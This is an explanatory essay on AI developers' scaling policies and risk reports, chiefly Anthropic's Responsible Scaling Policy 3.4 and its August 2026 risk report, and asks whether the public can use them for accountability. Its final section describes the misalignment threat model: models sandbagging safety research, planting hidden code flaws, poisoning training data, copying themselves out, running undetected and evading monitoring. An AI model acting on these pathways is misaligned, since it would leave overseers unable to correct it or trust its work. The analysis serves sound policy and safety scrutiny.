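# AI developers' scaling policies and risk reports: what they say and whether the public can use them

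## What these documents are and what accountability requires

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents about the catastrophic risks of their own products. A scaling policy, or safety framework, sets out how a developer will assess and limit these risks as its models grow more capable. A risk report gives the developer's judgement of how large the risk from its models is at a given date, with its reasons. A system card, published with a new model, describes how the developer tested the model and which safeguards it put in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most extensive set of these documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk.

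### The three kinds of document

Scaling policies include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes their common structure. Each policy defines capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. Each also commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed a threshold, and specifies what follows if it has. Regulators, auditors and members of the public consult these policies to find out what a developer has promised.

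A scaling policy stays in force until the developer replaces it. Anthropic has replaced its own often. The ninth version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an Anthropic governance body.

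A risk report describes the risks from a developer's models at a particular time. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, even if it has not released a new model. Each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date, as well as models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. Anthropic's specialists write the draft and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The report must give the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk for each threat model, which is a specific account of how a model could lead to serious harm. It must also explain whether the benefits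 justify the remaining risk.

Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, point out that system cards and risk reports both describe threat models, test results and safeguards. The risk report adds a judgement of the overall risk and the company's reasons for carrying on. A system card covers one model at one moment, so Zhu left system cards out of a study of developers' standing commitments. Readers can find what a company promised in its scaling policy, how dangerous it believes its models are in its risk report, and how a particular model did in testing in that model's system card.

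### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes that policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. A large push came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where companies promised governments they would publish such policies. Zhu's collection, from September 2026, covers twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

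Lawmakers then built on the policies. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to maintain one. A company's best-known policy may not be the one it keeps for legal purposes. Anthropic still calls the RSP voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, so readers need the framework to check Anthropic against the law and the RSP to check it against its own stated ambitions.

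Risk reports are newer than scaling policies. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed misalignment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims or in ways its developer did not intend and would reject. They judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of such behaviour by Anthropic's deployed models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Two reviews came out with the report, one internal and one by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. In the report, Anthropic (2025) described the reviews as a pilot of a possible future "accountability process".

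In February 2026, version 3.0 of the RSP made risk reports a standing requirement and dropped the earlier commitment to pause development if safeguards fell short. Anthropic (2026) announced new measures in that version meant to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. Williams and Freund at first disliked the update because it dropped the pause commitment, but they came to see the reports as partial compensation for that loss. At the time, they knew of no other frontier company that gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They remained uneasy that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The most recent of these reports is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August.

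### What it means to hold someone to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, compares the word "accountability" to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow definition. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

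The terms of this definition are broad. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The obligation can be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a voluntary scaling policy can fit the definition. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens argues that it should include the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever uses them, because without that possibility the actor is only providing information.

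Publication therefore provides only the first part of accountability. A developer that publishes a risk report has given information, and perhaps a justification. But publication gives nobody the right to question the developer and receive an answer, and the developer faces no consequences for a poor answer unless someone else imposes them. Bovens argues that openness in government is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what is disclosed.

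Anthropic's arrangements go somewhat beyond publication when an outside reviewer questions and judges a risk report. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February 2026 report and published both an original and an updated assessment. The updated assessment anticipated changes to the report, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. This is a real exchange between an actor and a forum, but the general public has no access to it and the reviewer has no power over the outcome. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the LTBT must also approve a report if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic says it intends reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its own employees, which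 leaves it to those two groups to impose any consequences.

Publishing reports can change conduct even when few people act on them. Bovens cites school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain, who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents used the reports to complain or to move their children, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. A developer that knows METR and the press will read its next report may well write and act more carefully. The parallel is imperfect because parents can choose another school, while people who bear the risk of an AI model may have no dealings with its developer.

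### Seeing without knowing

A different objection concerns the information itself. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) observes that ideas about holding systems accountable have long rested on transparency, and that people sometimes treat seeing a system as equivalent to knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The paper sets out ten limitations of that ideal. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises several of them, including the assumption that a system will stay the same while people examine it, and the risk of false confidence about systems too complex for anyone to comprehend.

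Ananny and Crawford were writing about algorithms, but part of their criticism also applies to scaling policies, even though these are prose that a patient person can read. Someone who reads that a developer rates a risk as "low" can't tell whether the rating is right without the evidence behind it and the ability to weigh that evidence. The models also keep changing after the date a risk report covers. Zhu extends the argument to revisions, since a person can read the whole current policy without knowing that a promise in it used to be stronger.

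Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, add that openness without understanding can give people a false sense of power and shift responsibility for oversight onto users who lack the training for it. Even readers who understand a disclosure may not change anything. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) treats transparency as a prerequisite for public accountability, but records the criticism that organisations often keep bad practices unless a public movement or a government presses them. These criticisms are reasons to set a standard for distinguishing useful disclosures from useless ones. They don't justify secrecy, because a developer that published nothing would leave its critics with less to work with.

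### Four tests of useful openness

The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) offers such a standard. The Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was writing about research data and started from the premise that "mere disclosure of data has very little value per se." It asked for "intelligent openness", which requires data to pass four tests. These tests also apply to scaling policies and risk reports, with some adjustment.

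- Accessible: people can readily find the material. For a scaling policy this has to include earlier versions, since a promise that has vanished from the web is hard to enforce. Anthropic keeps a dated list of past versions of the RSP. Zhu, collecting policies from all twelve developers, could not retrieve three versions known to have existed.
- Intelligible: those who wish to scrutinise the material can understand it. The Royal Society concluded that communication must differ for different audiences, because what is clear to a specialist in one field may be opaque to a specialist in another. In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report the treatment of misalignment alone fills more than sixty pages and rests on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims.
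- Assessable: recipients can judge how far to trust what they read. They need to be able to tell evidence from speculation, to gauge the competence of the people making the claims, and to learn who paid for the work and what interests might have influenced it. A risk report raises the last point sharply, since the company that sells the models also writes the assessment.
- Usable: others can put the material to purposes of their own, which requires suitable background information. For scientists that means reusing data. The nearest equivalent for a promise or a risk rating is being able to do something with it, such as compare two companies, put a precise question or decide whether to complain.

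The first chapter of the original is the better place to check these definitions, because a glossary a few pages earlier gives "intelligible" and "assessable" some of each other's meaning.

The Royal Society did not expect every citizen to judge raw evidence. Usually only an expert can tell whether a source is scientifically competent, and everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review. Non-specialists can therefore find a risk report assessable even if they cannot check its tests themselves, provided that independent experts have done so and published their verdict. The Royal Society also accepted limits on openness to protect commercial value, privacy, safety and security. A redacted report can still meet its criteria, but readers will struggle to assess the rest of the report if they cannot tell what kind of information is missing or whether it matters.

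Opening material to the wider public takes far more effort than sharing it with fellow specialists. The Royal Society gives the example of clinical trials. The regulator has well-defined rules for the data it must receive before it licenses a trial. A support group for patients who might take the drug being tested may also want the data, but it is much harder to work out what to give them and in what form.

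### Who reads the documents

All four tests depend on the reader. *Transparent to whom?*, a paper on algorithms in public and private organisations, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Scaling policies and risk reports have several audiences with different questions.

| Reader | What this reader needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Employees | Whether the published account matches what they see at work, and where they can report a breach |
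| Specialist readers, such as safety researchers and auditors | Whether the evidence supports the stated level of risk, and whether the redactions hide anything that would change the answer |
| Regulators | Whether the developer has published what the law requires, and whether it does what it published |
| Journalists | What is new, and which disclosure matters most |
| Investors | What could delay or stop a product, and what legal claims the developer may face |
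| Affected people, who bear the risks without a part in the decisions | What could happen to them, how likely the developer thinks it is, what it is doing about it, and where they can object |

Bovens calls a similar situation for public bodies "the problem of many eyes". Each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria, so forums can reach different verdicts on the same conduct, and one document will rarely serve them all.

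Specialists with enough access can disagree with a developer in precise terms. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Few outsiders could have reached the second conclusion with any confidence from the public text.

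Journalists work from the public text and on deadline. When the August report came out, most coverage led with Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, which had risen from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argued that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. For eleven months, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' conversations. It is debatable which fact is more serious, but the second was certainly harder to find, and a headline rating does not reveal it.

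Anthropic launched its public share offering on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An investor who had studied the scaling policy would have known that a pause was possible, but not what would trigger one. In April Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and version 3.4 of the policy leaves that decision to the company's judgement except in certain scenarios that depend on what competitors do.

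Employees are far better placed than affected people outside the company to hold Anthropic to account. Anthropic has committed to sharing the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, and it runs a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Affected people outside the company get the redacted report.

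## How to read a scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains promises, plans, forecasts and advice to other companies, and one paragraph can contain several of these. To find out what the company has committed to do, a reader has to ask six questions about each statement.

1. Who has to act? "We" means Anthropic, but some passages concern "a frontier developer", which may be nobody in particular.
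2. What sets the duty off? It could be a date, a test result or a judgement about competitors.
3. What must the actor do, and could anyone tell if it had not?
4. How strong is the verb? "Will" binds more tightly than "aim to", "strive to" or "expect to", and "may" does not bind at all.
5. What are the exceptions?
6. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the actor has done its duty?

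A policy can switch from "will" to "may" within a sentence. If an employee's report of a breach proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice". Anthropic has committed to telling the board but can choose whether to tell the public.

Precise requirements make breaches easy to spot. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy required model evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a fair reason, but Anthropic also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and flexible wording makes breaches harder to find.

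Here are the six questions applied to five statements in version 3.4. Anthropic is the actor in all of them.

| Duty | Trigger | Strength | Exceptions | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report | Every three to six months | "Will" | Anthropic may redact parts | Anyone can check the date |
| Keep up current protections against chemical and biological weapons, or improve them | Already in force | "Will" | Specifics may change; no guarantee against attackers who adapt | Anthropic, in its risk reports |
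| Reach the goals in the safety roadmap | Each goal's target date | "Not hard commitments" | Anthropic may change the goals | Anthropic |
| Delay development if ahead of all competitors and unable to show that risk is contained | A very capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | "Will" | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic |
| Tell the public about a serious breach | A substantiated report that involves a material safety risk | "May" | None needed | Anthropic |

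### Thresholds, plans and recommendations

The core of the policy is a three-column table. The left column lists the capability thresholds. The middle column summarises what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold, whatever other companies do. The right column describes what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

The right column has the most demanding language in the document, but it contains recommendations rather than promises. Anthropic uses them to guide its planning and lobbying, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For some thresholds, it says it expects to meet the recommendations. The condensed version below puts those expectations in a separate column.

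| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current "ASL-3" protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Yes, but without guarantees |
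| Models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses; advise policymakers | A similar argument that also covers well-funded teams | It gives no expectation |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings, where sabotage is plausible | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk in risk reports | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Yes, but without guarantees |
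| Models that automate or dramatically speed up research | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, attacks on its own safeguards, externally reviewed risk reports | A strong argument that covers users backed by powerful states, malicious insiders and the models' own aims | It expects only to lead the industry, broadly |

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. They include classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

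Every recommendation depends on a "strong argument", but the policy has no test for when an argument is strong enough. Earlier versions listed specific controls for some levels, which Anthropic came to consider too rigid. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. For now, each developer judges whether its own arguments are adequate, and Anthropic thinks the best remedy would be to have third parties with authority over all frontier developers make that judgment.

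### The roadmap

Anthropic sets out its plans in more detail in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The scaling policy requires Anthropic to maintain a roadmap and to report whether it reaches its goals, but does not require it to reach them. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot achieve it.

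A goal of this kind can still be easier to check than a firm promise in vague terms. Anthropic's bug bounty programme pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. In February 2026 the company set a goal of having an internal method that would do at least as well as all the participants together against its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence" and said how it would compare the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison between an automated system and bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic carried out the comparison itself, and the bounties it used concerned the filters for biological weapons, so a careful reader would also want to know how it dealt with chemical ones.

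The company changes its goals as it meets them or as its concerns change. After meeting its goal of launching "moonshot" security research, Anthropic replaced it in April with more detailed goals for the projects under way. The October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

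### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A contains the remaining part of the promise to hold back. It covers three situations, two of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
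- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument. It will match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and will delay until it does.
- A competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

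Suppose two companies are close behind Anthropic and one of them has weak safeguards. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic left this case out deliberately, arguing in the policy's introduction that if careful developers paused in such a race, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the promises also don't apply when Anthropic cannot find out what its competitors are doing, which it expects to be true in many cases.

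Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing outside these situations too. The pause in November 2026 is an example of what outsiders see of such a decision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This statement has an actor and a date, but the trigger for an extension is whether the company is satisfied with its own progress.

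### Who has the final say

When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, they also decide what the company will develop or deploy based on it. The board and the LTBT normally receive the report, the decision and the internal feedback afterwards. They can object, but the procedure does not require their consent.

The exception is for reports that cite the risks from other companies' models to justify going ahead, an argument Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must also publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and the steps it has taken to warn the public and encourage regulation. The report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision.

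The policy does not define "major role", and it leaves judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is one of the two people whose authority the exception limits, and may also be the one who decides whether it applies. An outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year and could notice if the company skipped a required vote, but the review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were right.

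### A worked example: automated AI research

The threshold for automated research and development (R&D) is the most pressing one, because Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met it. One of the two ways to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. For example, a model that could do all their work at four times the cost would meet the threshold.

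The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities overall improve.
- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also double the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
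- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The policy defines "double" as fitting two years of baseline progress into one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a baseline year, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scaleup in one year. A reader who instead doubles the nine gets 18, a threshold that is far too low because it corresponds to only about 1.3 times the baseline rate. In general, progress at *k* times the baseline rate gives a yearly scaleup of 9 to the power *k*.

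The threshold refers to twice the progress, not to researchers working twice as fast, which may not double progress. Version 3.0 left this unclear, and Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 after readers pointed it out. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, keeping the overall pace level, even though AI might then be doing much of the work. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

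An outsider can observe very little of this directly. Only Anthropic can test whether AI could replace its research staff, on its own work and at its own costs. Anyone can plot the benchmark scores of released models to estimate the rate of progress. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone are consistent with one model, Mythos, being a jump and the pace otherwise staying the same. Including the models Anthropic keeps for internal use raises the estimate to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Even Anthropic can't directly observe a world without AI assistance, so it has to estimate that comparison.

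Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* narrows the gap somewhat. It gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The share of research done by AI is relevant to whether automation explains a speed-up. The figures are Anthropic's own, but the company plans to let outside evaluators working inside it verify them.

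Even specialists with private access found the threshold hard to judge. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. On the policy's illustrative baseline, that is a scaleup of about 76-fold a year against the required 81-fold, a difference too small for any existing measurement to resolve. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold, although METR considered it plausible that they had.

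In November METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings alongside the policy and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed. The public has to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

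Anthropic announced its own assessment in filings for its share offering. In an amendment of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment eight days later, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at the time, so someone who followed only the safety documents could have missed it. Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

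The words "or expect" made this possible. They serve a good purpose, because benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. But they also make the decision depend on forecasts, and Anthropic has withheld some of them.

It is not entirely clear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. The middle column of the policy's table lists the planned measures, including comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, which AI then searches for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of the share offering that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Other duties, including the first two situations in Appendix A and the strictest rule on external review, depend on a particular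 model being "highly capable". The determination concerned a trend and future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest release, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold as a company without having a single model that triggers those duties. It is worth asking Anthropic directly whether it has such a model.

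### The dispute over version 3.0

The commitment to pause that version 3.0 dropped in February 2026 was much simpler than Appendix A. A model's level of capability triggered the pause, regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not stepping in as the company had hoped. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

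The first reason is well supported. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, and complained that the decision took assessments "more subjective than we would like". But uncertainty about a threshold is a weak reason for dropping the duty it triggers, since a company can act as if the threshold has been crossed whenever it cannot rule that out, as Anthropic had been doing. The argument that one company cannot meet the higher requirements is stronger. Anthropic's main example was a judgement by the research organisation RAND that its fifth and highest security level is "currently not possible", but even the industry-wide recommendations in version 3.4 call only for security at roughly the fourth level.

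In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post written in a personal capacity, Holden Karnofsky said he expected Anthropic's move away from "hard commitments" to upset people. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He also acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it could not later abandon.

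Critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. Karnofsky has a good answer on the wording alone, because a careful reader who asked the fifth of the six questions would have found the right to revise. But Anthropic also encouraged people to read the policy as a promise, and in 2025 it was still summarising it as "a public commitment". It also benefited from its reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He does not name the scaling policy, but people who chose an employer for that reason had cause to care whether its practices would last.

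The timing also supports the critics' argument. Anthropic says that the race it fears, in which reckless developers set the pace, "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the commitment before it became hard to keep. It could instead have kept the commitment and added an exception for that race. When Anthropic invoked the exception, outsiders could then have checked whether the race had arisen.

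Williams and Freund gave the update qualified support. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it would not follow. They thought the update could do more good than harm or the reverse, depending on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded. They hoped competitors would copy the roadmap and the risk reports, but worried that some would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate measures to compensate.

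## How to read a risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. It was still the latest in the series in early December, and the next is due by mid-February 2027. The August report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so it leaves out those the company has released since, such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

Hardly anyone needs to read a whole risk report. Each threat model has its own section that ends in a verdict, so a reader can choose one verdict and read the argument for it. Anthropic's February report describes the usual order of a section: the threat, the models that matter most, their capabilities, the safeguards and an overall assessment. The contents list is a good place to start, because even specialist journalists have confused the threat models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) placed the new misalignment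 rating under "Threat Model 2", which it described as a category of smaller hazards, but Anthropic lists misalignment as "Autonomy threat model 1" and treats it as a route to catastrophe.

The misalignment verdict is worth reading closely because it has the most explicit argument in the report and because Anthropic changed it in August from "very low" to "low".

### What the verdict is about

The threat is that an AI model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions and so make serious harm more likely later on. Anthropic's example is a model that alters the results of AI safety research. The report considers eight pathways, which fall into pairs:

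- holding back effort across safety research in general, or undermining particular pieces of it
- planting hidden flaws in code for later misaligned models to exploit, or poisoning the data that will train those models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there, or running undetected inside Anthropic
- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

The analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release.

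The meaning of a risk report depends heavily on what it counts as misalignment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition, which applies to single computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it can affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The definition therefore includes scheming that leaves no visible trace but excludes honest mistakes.

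In February, Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" in the threat. By April, in a risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, it had excluded them. The August rating therefore covers a narrower threat than February's, even though it is higher, and readers who compare only the ratings will miss that.

### The formula

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations after safeguards have done their work. It deals separately with misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose and with harm through pathways outside the eight. The rest it divides into three kinds:

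- Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think its models have.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, so it ought to show up in training or testing, but Anthropic has missed it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

The two unknown kinds enter the calculation only if they are severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of the eight pathways. For each kind,

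risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

If *p*, *h* and *u* stand for these factors, and the subscripts for known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, the whole is

*R* = *p*ₖ*h*ₖ*u*ₖ + *p*ₚ*h*ₚ*u*ₚ + *p*꜀*h*꜀*u*꜀

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition. He doubts that it helps much, since nobody knows how to measure the factors. Anthropic's case rests mainly on its numbered claims, most of which are that one factor or another is small.

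| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Fairly low: prevention is only "somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Claim 4 covers probability and harm together and rates them low | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

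Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. It is not in the table because it isn't about any one factor, but several of the other claims depend on it.

The table below illustrates this dependence with invented figures, which are not estimates of the actual risk. Harm is on a scale where 100 is a global catastrophe. The middle column assumes that Claim 1 is true, and the right-hand column assumes that it is false.

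| Kind of misalignment | Models are poor at hiding | Models are good at hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 × 50 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.05 × 50 × 0.8 = 2.00 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Total | 0.35 | 3.25 |

In the middle column, pervasive misalignment accounts for more than half of the risk, although its probability is only 1%. Raising that probability alone to 5% would more than triple the total, to 1.15. Doubling the harm from known misalignment would raise it only to 0.40. The total therefore depends most on the probability of pervasive misalignment, which nobody has observed.

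In the example, the total is nine times higher in the right-hand column because several factors rise at once, though none rises more than fivefold. A model that hides well is more likely to have a problem that tests miss, and its monitors will stop less of the damage. A reader with limited time should read the evidence for Claim 1 first.

### What "low" and "very low" tell the reader

Anthropic does not put numbers into its formula, so readers can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. They do know that "low" is worse than "very low", and the report gives some clues about what the terms mean.

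Anthropic's February report has the best clues to how the risk changes as companies hand more work to models. It describes two illustrative cases. Serious harm of this kind would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic's own description of its practice in August is some way from the first case, with Model 2 in heavy internal use and Claude writing a large majority of the code merged into its production systems.

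February's report also indicated how much harm was at stake. Anthropic prioritised versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2 per cent to 3 per cent or from 20 per cent to 30 per cent. Readers cannot tell how much danger that adds without knowing the starting likelihood.

Anthropic has now rated this threat four times, beginning with the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues.

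| Date | Main subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The April wording records a rise in risk that the headline phrase "very low" would have hidden. That label evidently covers a range, and risk can grow within the range for months before the label changes.

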